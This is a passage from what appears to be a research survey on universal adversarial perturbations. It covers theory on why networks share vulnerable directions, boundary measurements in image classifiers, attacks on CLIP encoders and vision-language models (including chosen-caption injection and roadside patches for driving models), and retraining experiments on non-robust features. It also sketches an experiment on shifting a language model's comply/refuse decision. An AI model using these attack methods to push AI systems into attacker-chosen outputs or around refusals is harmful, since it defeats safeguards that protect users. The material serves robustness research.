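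In these theorems, subtracting z flips the model's prediction on points labelled +1, and adding z flips it on points labelled −1. One fixed vector therefore fools only about half the inputs when the classes are balanced, as in a two-class linear model. But subtracting z from every input makes the model classify almost all of them as −1. As a targeted attack, −z therefore has a success rate near 100%, compared with a baseline of 50%, and so resembles a trigger that pushes a language model towards one chosen output.

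### An example with 100 clusters

Let d = 10,000 and suppose there are k = 100 clusters with no noise, so every input equals its cluster mean. The means are orthogonal and have length 100. Half the clusters have the label +1 and half have −1.

The linear rule w = Σ yⱼμⱼ/d sums all the clusters and outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every mean. The length of w is √(k/d) = 0.1, so every mean lies 10 from the boundary, and adding a vector just longer than that can change the label the rule assigns. For a positive mean, this vector contains 1% of each of the 100 means, with signs chosen so that every contribution lowers the score. The positive mean loses only 1% of its own component, and the other 99% of the drop in the score comes from the small amounts of the other means. The moved point is still 140 from the nearest mean with the wrong label, compared with 141 before.

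The robust network of Frei and colleagues has one neuron per cluster, with weights 4μⱼ/d and bias −2. A neuron's input is 4 − 2 = 2 on its own cluster's mean and −2 on every other mean, where it is inactive. After the shift of length 10, the correct neuron still has an input of 1.96, and the others are at −1.96 or below. Since each weight vector has length 0.04, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 2/0.04 = 50 to bring the output to 0. To change the label, the attacker must also activate a neuron of the other class, which raises the required length to about 71. This is half the distance between two means, so no classifier could require a longer perturbation at both.

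The table compares this network with two others, all rescaled so that their outputs on the means are +1 or −1. The value of ½‖θ‖² is the smallest possible without changing what the network computes. The last two columns give the length that a perturbation must exceed.

| Network | ½‖θ‖² | To flip one positive mean | To flip all 50 positive means with one vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per cluster, negative biases | 100 | 71 | 99 |
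| One neuron per cluster, no biases | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| One neuron per label, no biases | 0.14 | 10 | 10 |

One neuron can serve 50 clusters without a very large weight vector, because the sum of 50 orthogonal vectors of equal length is only √50 times as long as one of them. The maximum-margin problem favors the networks lower in the table, which are also easier to attack. In the bottom row, the boundary normal is the same for all the positive means, so a fixed perturbation can be as short as an input-specific one. The robust network also has a universal perturbation, but that perturbation is mostly a nearly full-strength mean from the other class. Adding it puts the input about halfway between two clusters, where it is no longer clear that the original label is right.

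### Why training cannot reach the robust network

At a KKT point, the weights and bias of neuron j satisfy

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ.

Both sums run over the training points, and no λᵢ is negative. sᵢⱼ is 1 if neuron j is active on xᵢ, 0 if it is inactive, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if it is exactly at the threshold. Each neuron's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and its bias is the sum of the same coefficients. A neuron with weights 4μ/d for a single cluster would have a bias of 4/d, which is 0.0004 in the example. The robust network requires a bias of −2, so gradient flow cannot converge to it even though it classifies everything correctly.

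The same equations give the shared direction. Let u = Σ yᵢxᵢ, the direction of z. For a neuron with positive vⱼ,

wⱼ·u = vⱼ Σ λᵢsᵢⱼ(d + cross terms).

The d term comes from xᵢ·xᵢ. The cross terms are inner products between different training points and can subtract at most mp, which the limit on m keeps to about d/3. So wⱼ·u cannot be negative when vⱼ is positive, and by the same argument it cannot be positive when vⱼ is negative. Subtracting a positive multiple of u from any input therefore never raises the pre-activation of a neuron with positive vⱼ or lowers that of a neuron with negative vⱼ.

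If a negative neuron were far below its activation threshold, raising its input would not affect the output, and the attack could still fail. The KKT conditions prevent this by limiting how far below the threshold a negative neuron can be on any positive training point. Vardi and colleagues split z into two parts. The first brings every negative neuron at least to its threshold, and the second lowers the output by 2, from +1 to −1.

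Their experiments suggest that the limit on m is an artifact of the proof. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, steadily raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92% of the points ended up with margins within 10% of the smallest, and a perturbation much shorter than √d along a single direction, with the appropriate sign, changed the predicted labels of all those points. Varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. Because the labels were random, the networks could only memorize them, so a universal direction can arise even when there is no rule to learn.

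### Finer labels and a different activation

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes what the hidden neurons learn, which the limit theorems do not. It follows gradient descent through a finite number of steps, assuming exactly orthogonal clusters and very small initial weights, with the output weights fixed and only the hidden layer trained. It proves that the weights of every positive neuron come close to a multiple of the sum of all the positive cluster means, and those of every negative neuron to a multiple of the sum of the negative means. This result, which the paper calls feature averaging, is the bottom row of the table, with many copies of each neuron. The network's accuracy on new inputs is nearly perfect, but it falls almost to zero when an attacker may use perturbations of order √(d/k).

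They then kept the data but changed the labels, so that the network had to predict which of the k clusters an input came from instead of +1 or −1. Each neuron then aligns with a single cluster mean. Adding up the predicted probabilities of the positive clusters, and separately those of the negative clusters, gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d.

The classifier computes probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and so protects it against many small contributions. Suppose each cluster in the 100-cluster example has a score of 10 at its own mean. The shift of length 10 lowers the correct score to 9.9 and raises 50 wrong ones to 0.1, but the total probability of the wrong label increases only from 0.23% to 0.28%.

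Finer labels alone do not guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues constructed another network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but keeps the averages inside each neuron, and it is still vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k). The outcome also depends on which network training finds, and they proved that training learns the separate features in this setting.

To test this on real images, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and retrained the last two layers of a ResNet18. With two labels, each weight vector correlated about equally with all five classes in its group, whereas with ten labels it correlated mainly with one class. ResNet18 models trained from scratch with ten labels were also more robust on the two-group task than those trained with two. This last result supports the claim about labels better than the claim about a shared direction, because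 the attack was input-specific. Finer labels also cannot be a complete remedy, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations for classifiers trained on a thousand classes, although a class such as "bus" may itself contain many clusters.

Changing the activation function can also prevent averaging, even with only two labels. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version, φ(w·x)^p/‖w‖^(p−1), which is the ordinary ReLU when p = 1. For an input of length 1, this equals the ReLU output times cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights.

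The exponent matters most early in training, when the weights are still small and mainly change direction. A ReLU neuron that produces positive outputs turns towards an equally weighted sum of the positive points that activate it, and away from the negative ones. With p = 3, each point's influence is proportional to the squared cosine of its angle with the neuron. If one cluster has a cosine of 0.2 and another 0.1, the first has four times the influence, so the neuron turns further towards it and the difference grows. Min and Vidal therefore expected each neuron to settle on one cluster, as happened in their simulations with ten clusters.

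The power also shrinks the many small contributions that add up in the linear rule. If we rescale the means in the 100-cluster example to length 1 and apply the same 1% shift with p = 3, the correct neuron gives 0.99³ = 0.97, and 50 wrong ones together give 50 × 0.01³ = 0.00005.

In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) then proved that gradient flow converges to such a network for p > 2 when the clusters are tight and the initial weights are small. The trained network is close to as robust as any classifier can be on these data. The proof requires every neuron to start clearly closer to one cluster mean than to the others. Random initial weights do not satisfy this condition, but networks that started with them still became robust in experiments. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker on real data. In the 2024 tests on whether a handwritten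 digit is odd or even, larger p made networks more robust, but their neurons did not learn individual digits.

In these results, the adversarial direction z resembles both a data shortcut and a by-product of training. As with a shortcut, anyone with the training set can compute z without access to a model, and each of its components belongs to a real cluster and is useful evidence about the label. But finer labels or a different activation can remove the vulnerability without any change to the images. In this setting, the data determine the direction, but whether the network is vulnerable along it depends on the training setup. So if a universal perturbation stops working when the architecture changes, that does not show that the perturbation was unrelated to the data.

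### Deep networks and language models

The first half of the argument extends well beyond two layers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) proves that gradient descent converges in direction to a KKT point for a broad class of deep networks, including some with residual connections (links that skip layers), provided they meet conditions on scaling and on how well they separate the data. The second half, which goes from a KKT point to a shared adversarial direction, does not extend in the same way. It relies on the output weight vⱼ of a two-layer network having the same sign for every input. In a deeper network, the first-layer weights are still sums of training inputs, but a neuron's effect on the output depends on the layers above it and can be positive for one input and negative for another, so the argument that wⱼ·u has a fixed sign fails. The boundary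 normals of different images might still line up, but that has to be measured.

Depth alone may not help. In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, Min and Vidal found in 2025 that a four-layer ReLU network was still far from the best possible robustness, as were a network with a tanh activation and a linear classifier.

The theorems' assumptions about data are the main reason to doubt that they apply to photographs. In the example above, with d = 10,000 and k = 100, Frei and colleagues' conditions allow noise vectors of length only about 0.24 around means of length 100. If the noise is about as long as the means, the conditions require more than 8 billion dimensions for 100 orthogonal clusters, far more than an ordinary photograph has. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since Li and colleagues observed averaging with ten equally noisy clusters in 3,072 dimensions.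 But ordinary photographs have no obvious orthogonal clusters in pixel space. The assumption is more plausible for the internal features of a trained network. Li and colleagues tested it there, and *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate clusters of this kind to derive robustness guarantees. As with superposition, though, a shared direction among internal features yields a universal pixel pattern only if the earlier layers respond similarly to different images.

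Real training also stops long before the limit. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied gradient descent on a network with two neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1. The boundary moves towards the ideal position halfway between the points, but for almost all initial weights its distance from there shrinks only like 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a million to a trillion. A theorem about the limit may therefore have little bearing on an actual trained network. This problem affects the results of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues more than those of Li and colleagues, whose averages appear after a finite number of steps.

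The optimizer also affects which solution training reaches. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) reviews results for linear models in which different algorithms maximize margins under different measures of length. Large models are usually trained with optimizers such as Adam rather than plain gradient descent, so the solution they reach, and any adversarial direction shared across inputs, could be different.

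The available theorems for language models concern much simpler systems. The transformer is the architecture behind most language models, and *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) can apply the maximum-margin theorem to a simplified version because that version is linear in the trained weights. The closest counterpart for text is *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025). In its one-layer attention model, a single trained vector determines which tokens of a sequence receive attention. If the direction of that vector converges under gradient flow, it selects the "completely positive" and "completely negative" tokens, roughly those that occur with only one label. The theorem does not prove that adding such a token to different texts would move the output the same way each time, though that is a natural guess, and it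 does not address robustness.

Text also differs from the theorems because an attacker can't add a small fraction of a cluster to a sentence. A model could have a shared vulnerable direction in its internal activity that no short string reaches, and a string that does reach it might change much else. Predicting the next token means choosing among tens of thousands of possibilities, which is closer to the fine-grained supervision that separated features for Li and colleagues. Later training that rewards only a coarse distinction, such as whether to comply or refuse, is closer to their two-label task, and fine-tuning can teach a model a constant internal shift. One could test the analogy by fine-tuning copies of a model on the same requests, training some to output only "comply" or "refuse" and others to give the specific reason for refusing. If feature averaging carries over, one fixed shift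 in internal activity should change the answer to many kinds of request more easily in the first group.

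## Measurements of decision boundaries in image classifiers

For the two-layer networks in the theorems, one can calculate the shared adversarial direction from the training data, but nobody can do this for a deep network trained on photographs. Researchers have instead searched for vectors that fool such a network on many images, then measured its decision boundary around those images to learn why the vectors work.

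### One vector built up over many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built each of their 2016 perturbations by working through a base set one image at a time. The search starts with a perturbation v = 0. If adding v to an image already changes its label, the search skips that image. Otherwise it computes the shortest extra vector that takes the shifted image across the decision boundary, and adds it to v. Whenever v exceeds the size limit ξ, the search replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit, a step called projection. If ξ limits Euclidean length, projection shortens v without changing its direction; if ξ limits the largest change to any pixel value, projection cuts every larger change down to ξ. A correction for one image can undo an earlier one, so the search makes several passes and stops when v fools the classifier on the desired share of the base set.

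The base set had 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten for each of 1,000 classes, and each vector could change a pixel value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each vector was then tested on 50,000 new photographs, using the network it was made for and five others. Each row of the table gives the fooling rates of one vector, in percent.

| Vector computed for | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
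|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94 | 72 | 48 | 42 | 42 | 47 |
| CaffeNet | 74 | 93 | 48 | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| GoogLeNet | 46 | 44 | 79 | 39 | 40 | 46 |
| VGG-16 | 63 | 56 | 57 | 78 | 73 | 63 |
| VGG-19 | 64 | 57 | 54 | 74 | 78 | 58 |
| ResNet-152 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 47 | 46 | 84 |

When tested on the network it was computed for, each vector had a fooling rate at most two percentage points higher for the base set than for new images, so the vectors had hardly overfitted. Even a vector computed from a base set of 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

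That last figure depends as much on the search method as on the network. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compared several searches on AlexNet with 500 base images. The 2016 search reached a fooling rate of 49%, and the newest reached 96%. A fooling rate is only a lower bound on how vulnerable a network is to fixed perturbations, because a better search may find a vector that fools the network more often.

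On networks other than the ones they were computed for, the vectors fooled between 39% and 74% of images. The highest rates were between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth. Transfer also depended on direction, since the VGG-16 vector fooled GoogLeNet on 57% of images but the GoogLeNet vector fooled VGG-16 on only 39%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave no fooling rate for random noise under the same pixel limit, so some of the lower figures may partly reflect ordinary sensitivity to noise.

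### Evidence that images share boundary normals

To investigate why a single perturbation can fool a network on most images, "Universal adversarial perturbations" compares different vectors of the same length on CaffeNet. Each vector has a Euclidean length of 2,000, while the average image has a length of about 50,000. The universal vector changed the network's label for 85% of new images, and random vectors did so for 10%. The sum of the input-specific perturbations for all the images used to compute the universal vector also did much worse than the universal vector.

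Random noise must have a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. This is about √d times the distance to the decision boundary, so the typical distance is about 50. If the boundary's normals near different images were unrelated, the best universal vector would have to be about as long as the noise. A universal vector of length 2,000 is only a tenth as long as the noise, but about 40 times as long as the shortest perturbation for one image.

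Very slight alignment would be enough to explain this. In the earlier example where every pair of normals has the same cosine c, the common vector is at most 1/√c times as long as an input-specific one. Setting 1/√c to 40 gives c ≈ 0.0006. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative. Comparing normals two at a time could therefore miss the alignment, so a test has to pool many normals.

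Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to normals of the decision boundary. They computed the normal near each of many images, scaled it to length 1, and stacked the normals as the columns of a matrix. The decomposition finds the direction along which the squared components of all the normals have the largest sum, then repeats the search among directions orthogonal to those already found. The singular values are the square roots of these sums. For random unit vectors they decline slowly, because no direction is special. For CaffeNet's normals they fell quickly, so a small number of directions accounted for much of the normals' total squared length.

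They then drew random vectors of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the top 100 directions. These fooled the classifier on 38% of images not used in the decomposition, compared with 10% for random vectors of the same length from the whole space. The rate is higher because a random vector of this length in 100 dimensions has a component of about 200 along any boundary normal in that space, four times the typical distance to the boundary. In the whole space, the component is only about 5.

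The 38% is also more impressive than it looks, because the decomposition uses squared components and so finds shared axes but doesn't capture which way each normal points along them. If each image had a single flat boundary nearby, a random vector would push about half of the images away from their boundaries, so it could fool at most 50% on average. The search does better because it chooses the direction and sign that fool the most images.

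GoogLeNet is vulnerable in more than one direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five universal perturbations for it by shuffling the base set. When the perturbations were scaled to unit length, no two had an inner product above 0.1, whereas the inner products would have been close to 1 if only one direction could fool the network. But the five looked similar, and 0.1 is about the typical size of the inner product between random unit vectors in 100 dimensions, so they could easily all lie in one subspace of modest dimension. The existence of several vulnerable directions also helps explain why fine-tuning a network on a few such perturbations gives it only limited protection.

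The wrong labels also had a pattern. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from one class to another whenever the perturbation gave most images of the first class the label of the second. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most of the arrows in each cluster led to the same label, which they called a dominant label. The search did not target any particular label, but it produced something close to a targeted attack, much like the perturbation −z in the theorems. They hypothesized that the dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so that an image pushed in almost any effective direction is likely to land in one of those regions.

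### Boundaries that curve towards the image

The same group's 2017 analysis explained the small size of universal perturbations by the curvature of the decision boundary. Suppose the nearest boundary point is at distance 1 from an image, and in some direction perpendicular to the normal at that point, the boundary bends around the image along a circle of radius R. A vector in that direction, or its opposite, reaches the boundary at length √(2R − 1), which is 4.4 for R = 10. Neither vector would ever reach a flat boundary.

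By the theorem from this analysis, if almost all images have a decision boundary with curvature of at least κ in most directions of one shared m-dimensional subspace, then a universal perturbation exists with length of about 1/√κ, plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√m). The extra term allows for a vector that happens to point partly away from an image's boundary, and it shrinks as m grows. The result holds even if the boundary normals are not aligned.

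Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the assumption on LeNet, a small network, using CIFAR-10. They averaged the second derivatives that describe the boundary near 100 training images and took the directions with the largest positive curvature. On unseen images, the boundary also bent towards the image along these directions, but was almost flat in random directions. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by the high-curvature directions fooled nearly 85% of unseen images, and were one-fifth as long as random noise would need to be. The 2016 search worked about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the space of LeNet's normals did considerably worse, as one would expect if the sign of the normals mattered.

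The curved directions of LeNet also partly coincided with those of a different network, Network-in-Network. This is a plausible reason why universal perturbations transfer.

That analysis gives good evidence for shared directions but weaker evidence that curvature causes them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that how easily an attacker can fool a classifier depends on the distance to the boundary. Curvature therefore matters only insofar as it brings the boundary closer along the attack direction.

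*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found, for each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, up to 50 mutually orthogonal directions in which the boundary was close. The distance increased slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, so the nearby errors are not isolated points or thin spikes. At every boundary point examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, which contradicts the simple picture of a boundary that closes in from all sides. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary bent away. This is compatible with the 2017 result, which concerns directions selected for their positive curvature, but it means that those directions are not representative.

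Paiton and colleagues found a separate set of directions for each image, so their result does not show that different images share them. Nor does a test in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), which uses a small subspace derived from the network's structure at each input. Removing the part of each perturbation that lies in this subspace cut attack success from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same size cut it only to 25.42%. Adversarial perturbations can thus be confined to a few directions at each image even if those directions differ between images.

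### Directions that classifiers use for accuracy

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) studied what the shared directions do when nobody is attacking the network, which the singular values and curvatures do not show. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, they found highly curved directions for each class separately and plotted the class's score as an image moves along one of them.

In a CIFAR-10 network, one direction associated with "frog" was a faint pattern of diamond stripes. Adding the pattern to a picture of a deer made the network label it a frog. Adding or subtracting it had the same effect on almost any picture. Perturbing pictures of frogs along another direction made the network label them as something else. Perturbations along flat directions had almost no effect on the scores.

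The curves for different images had nearly the same shape, shifted up or down, so the score was close to a sum of two parts, one that depends only on how much of the stripe pattern the image contains and one that depends on everything else. This is an input-agnostic failure, because the network treats the stripes as evidence for a frog whatever else is in the image. It also offers another explanation of dominant labels, because a vector that adds evidence for one class to every image will change the predicted label of many of them to that class.

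Jetley and colleagues tested whether the networks use these directions on ordinary images by keeping only the part of each image that lies in a chosen subspace. A relatively small number of highly curved directions often preserved most of the accuracy, while an equal number of flat directions did not. They then projected several kinds of adversarial perturbation, including universal ones, onto the same subspaces. The subspaces that mattered most for accuracy also contained most of the perturbations' length. Attacks restricted to subspaces that contributed little to classification required much larger perturbations.

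They concluded that discarding the vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy, and illustrated this by shrinking images and enlarging them again before classification. For AlexNet, shrinking from 227 to 100 pixels per side reduced accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. Input-specific perturbations computed for the original network then fooled 41.65% of images instead of 100%. Making the perturbations ten times as large raised the share fooled to 88.30%, although their norm was still only about 1.5% of the images' norm.

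These results count against the idea that universal perturbations exploit directions the network otherwise ignores, but they do not show that each vulnerable direction is useful by itself. Natural images vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others, and Jetley and colleagues found that attacks are most effective in the subspaces that contain most of the image. Some overlap between useful and vulnerable subspaces was to be expected, because a network can hardly classify images that have lost their recognizable content. A subspace that is useful as a whole can also contain vectors that carry no information about the right label. These results therefore leave open whether universal perturbations carry useful features, which retraining experiments can test.

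Their results also make it harder to single out curvature as the cause of vulnerability. Singular vectors of ordinary input-specific perturbations, computed without second derivatives, gave much the same ranking of directions as curvature did. Class scores also changed steeply in the highly curved directions, so curvature may correlate with vulnerability without causing it.

### Sensitivity in the early layers

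*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) provides some evidence on whether a network's early layers respond to different images in the same way, a question that both the superposition theory and the clustering theorems left open.

For a small change ε to an image x, the output of a hidden layer changes by approximately J(x)ε, where J(x) is the matrix of the layer's derivatives at x. "Art of Singular Vectors and Universal Adversarial Perturbations" looked for the single ε that produces the largest total change in a layer's output over 64 images, with the same pixel limit of 10 as the 2016 search for universal perturbations. The calculation uses neither labels nor the decision boundary, but the best ε for VGG-19 still fooled it on 60% of 50,000 images. The best for VGG-16 and ResNet50 reached 52% and 44%. With only 16 base images, the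 method reached 56% on VGG-19. In the paper's own comparison, the 2016 search reached only about 20% with 128 images.

Layers near the input gave the best results, and many of the patterns looked like dense arrangements of edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that the patterns closely resembled other researchers' visualizations of an edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet. They suggested that networks of different designs all learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disrupts all of them. In support of this, the VGG-19 vector fooled VGG-16 on 60% of images and ResNet50 on 47%, slightly more than those networks' own vectors did.

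A larger effect on a hidden layer did not always cause more errors. In VGG-16, the singular value was 6,283 at one layer and 1,166 at another, but the fooling rates were 50% and 52%. The networks also tended to assign the new labels with low confidence. ResNet50 labeled one photograph "mashed potato" with 94.2% probability before the attack and "stole" with 21.7% after it. In cases like this, the perturbation seems to have obscured the evidence in the image, unlike the stripes, which added evidence for a particular class.

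### What a correlated boundary cannot reveal

All these measurements describe trained networks, so they show that different images share vulnerable directions but not why. There are at least three possible causes, and each would make the singular values fall rapidly. Photographs have edges and textures in common, so any model that learns from them may become sensitive to the same patterns. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in every image, which could align its responses even if the data did not. Gradient descent can also merge separate features into one direction, as the theorems prove for small networks.

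Transfer between networks only partly narrows the possible explanations, because the six networks in the 2016 table learned from the same photographs and were also all convolutional networks trained by variants of gradient descent. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) favors the data as the explanation, suggesting that models trained on natural images learn similar low-level features even in different domains. Like the guess about edges, this is reasonable, but measurements of correlated boundaries alone cannot confirm it.

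Paiton and colleagues compared networks and found that the decision boundary's curvature and distance from the images depended much more on the training method than on architecture or test accuracy. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it, even when the architecture stayed the same. But the two architectures tested were both residual networks, and adversarial training changes both the objective and the images the network learns from, so the result does not isolate one cause. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still describes it as an open question whether adversarial vulnerability comes mainly from the interaction between data and high-dimensional geometry or from the architecture.

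### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers offer a partial test of the architectural explanation. They divide an image into small squares and combine information across all of them, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. If convolution alone caused universal failures, attacks developed on convolutional networks should have little effect on transformers.

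In *Vision Transformers* (2025), visible patterns developed on convolutional networks made three transformers miss 40%, 66% and 99.97% of the people in test images. The three models share the same basic architecture, so architecture alone cannot explain the differences. Their training differed, with the least vulnerable model learning from ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and the most vulnerable learning without labels. Because the patterns were visible, these percentages are not comparable with fooling rates for faint perturbations.

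Most recent work concerns models that combine images and text. CLIP is a family of image and text encoders trained to give a picture and its caption similar internal representations, and many vision-language models use a CLIP encoder to process images. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used 64 CLIP encoders to compute one faint perturbation, which changed each pixel value by at most 12 out of 255, and tested it on nine other encoders. It reduced accuracy by an average of 76% across eight classification datasets, compared with 48% for a perturbation computed on a single encoder.

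These figures are relative losses in accuracy, not fooling rates. On CIFAR-10 the loss was 88%, which would cut an encoder's accuracy from 90% to about 11%, close to chance for ten classes. On ImageNet it was 63%. The same perturbation also lowered the scores of four vision-language models, although nobody had optimized it for captioning or answering questions. The table gives the percentage losses.

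| Model | Captions (COCO) | Questions (OK-VQA) | Questions (VizWiz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 64 | 54 | 67 |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 53 | 28 | 42 |
| LLaVA-7B | 30 | 32 | 40 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29 | 18 | 4 |

The effect ranges from severe to almost none across the four models. All are open models from 2023, so the results do not establish how vulnerable the strongest models of late 2026 are.

A vision-language model can fail by giving a worse answer or by giving the attacker's chosen answer. *VisInject* (2026) scores these outcomes separately, because a perturbation that disrupts an answer need not insert a particular one. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) achieved the second, harder outcome on the captioning model BLIP. One fixed change to 7 of the 577 squares in an image, optimized on only 20 images, produced a chosen caption in 94% to 96% of cases. With 3 squares, success depended heavily on the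 target word, at 80% for "bottle" and 24% for "dough". Each test set had only 50 images. The altered squares are plainly visible, so the attack is closer to placing a misleading object in the picture than to adding an imperceptible vector.

Models that take several images at once are also vulnerable. In *LAMP* (2026), universal perturbations against one such model succeeded in 70% of cases despite a defense. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) instead measures transfer across models. In its simulations, roadside patches optimized for one driving model were 73% to 91% as effective on another. But the study used only two scenarios, a crosswalk and a highway, so it provides little evidence of success across inputs.

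Untargeted perturbations for ordinary classifiers usually look meaningless, but many of the CLIP perturbations found by Huang and colleagues resemble buildings mixed with fragments of text. The encoders, however, associated them with unrelated things such as cheese. When Huang and colleagues used encoders trained on remote-sensing images, the perturbations looked like remote-sensing images instead. Changing the images used to optimize the perturbation made little difference to how well it transferred. These results suggest that the visible pattern comes from the encoder's training data, though a resemblance judged by eye is weak evidence that the encoder uses the pattern to recognize anything.

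## Retraining experiments on what universal perturbations contain

To test whether perturbations contain anything useful for recognizing objects, researchers can train a new network on images in which the perturbations are the only reliable clue to the label, then test it on ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues introduced this test for input-specific perturbations, and Park and colleagues repeated it with universal ones.

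### Training on images that look mislabeled

Ilyas and colleagues started with a network trained normally on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked one of the ten classes at random, computed a small perturbation that made the network assign that class, and changed the image's label to match. For example, they labeled a photo of a dog "ship" if the perturbation made the network classify it as a ship. To a person, the new set looks like ordinary photographs with random labels. A second network trained only on this set labeled 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9%.

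The second network did much better than chance on real photographs, so at least part of what the perturbations add must also distinguish real ships from other things. If the perturbations towards "ship" had consisted only of some pixel pattern that the first network weighted heavily but that has nothing to do with ships, the second network would have learned to detect that pattern. Real photographs of ships don't contain it, so the second network would have done no better than chance.

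In another version, they replaced the random labels with a fixed shift, so that every cat was labeled a deer and every dog a frog. The visible animal predicts the training label perfectly, but a network that learns from the visible animal will label normal images of dogs as frogs. The new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of normal test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%, so it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label to only 5.8% of the test images and the shifted label to 65.5%.

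In another experiment, the researchers changed the data but kept the training method fixed. They rebuilt each training image to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained normally on these images was 48.2% accurate under an attack that reduced the accuracy of one trained normally on the original images to 4.5%. Vulnerability to input-specific attacks therefore depends partly on the training data.

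### Leaked features, bugs and copying

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out another way the second network could succeed. For example, a feature might equal +1 on cats and −1 on dogs. A perturbation that moves it by 0.1 cannot reverse its sign, so the feature is robust. Random relabeling reduces its correlation with the label to zero, but moving the feature by 0.1 towards each new label makes the correlation slightly positive. A network could learn from this weak correlation with an ordinary visible feature.

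To measure the leakage, Goh trained a linear model that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy from the random-label data and 6.8% from the shifted-label data. (The total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the ImageNet result.) Nonlinear features might leak more. But leakage can't explain the shifted-label result, because the robust features there point to the wrong class, and Goh accepts that non-robust features probably account for most of that result.

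In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. Nakkiran computed perturbations that fooled one network but not ten others trained from different random starting weights. These perturbations produced the target class 98.6% of the time on the original network and 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one. Ordinary perturbations produced it 52.1% of the time on a new network. In the shifted-label test, a network trained on images with Nakkiran's perturbations labeled 2.5% of normal images correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%.

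Nakkiran also constructed a task with no vulnerable features in the data. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a network that had memorized the wrong labels failed on almost all test images after changes of 0.01. Stopping training early produced a robust network.

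Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing bugs won't remove the problem. That seems right, and Nakkiran's result supports a related finding. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on the shifted-label data and found that those that learned more from it were also easier to fool with perturbations from the original network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they don't transfer and networks don't learn from them.

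Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network might be copying the first. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the test works across architectures, so the second network can't be copying weights, and that copied features would help on real photographs only if they were predictive. The two sides largely agree that the perturbations pass on part of what the first network learned from its data. The second network's accuracy measures how much is passed on.

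The result also constrains the superposition theory that Gorton and Lewis tested. If a perturbation worked only through accidental overlaps between features in one network, a second network would learn little from it. The theory is compatible with this result only if the overlaps are similar across networks, perhaps because the networks learned from the same data.

### The same test with universal perturbations

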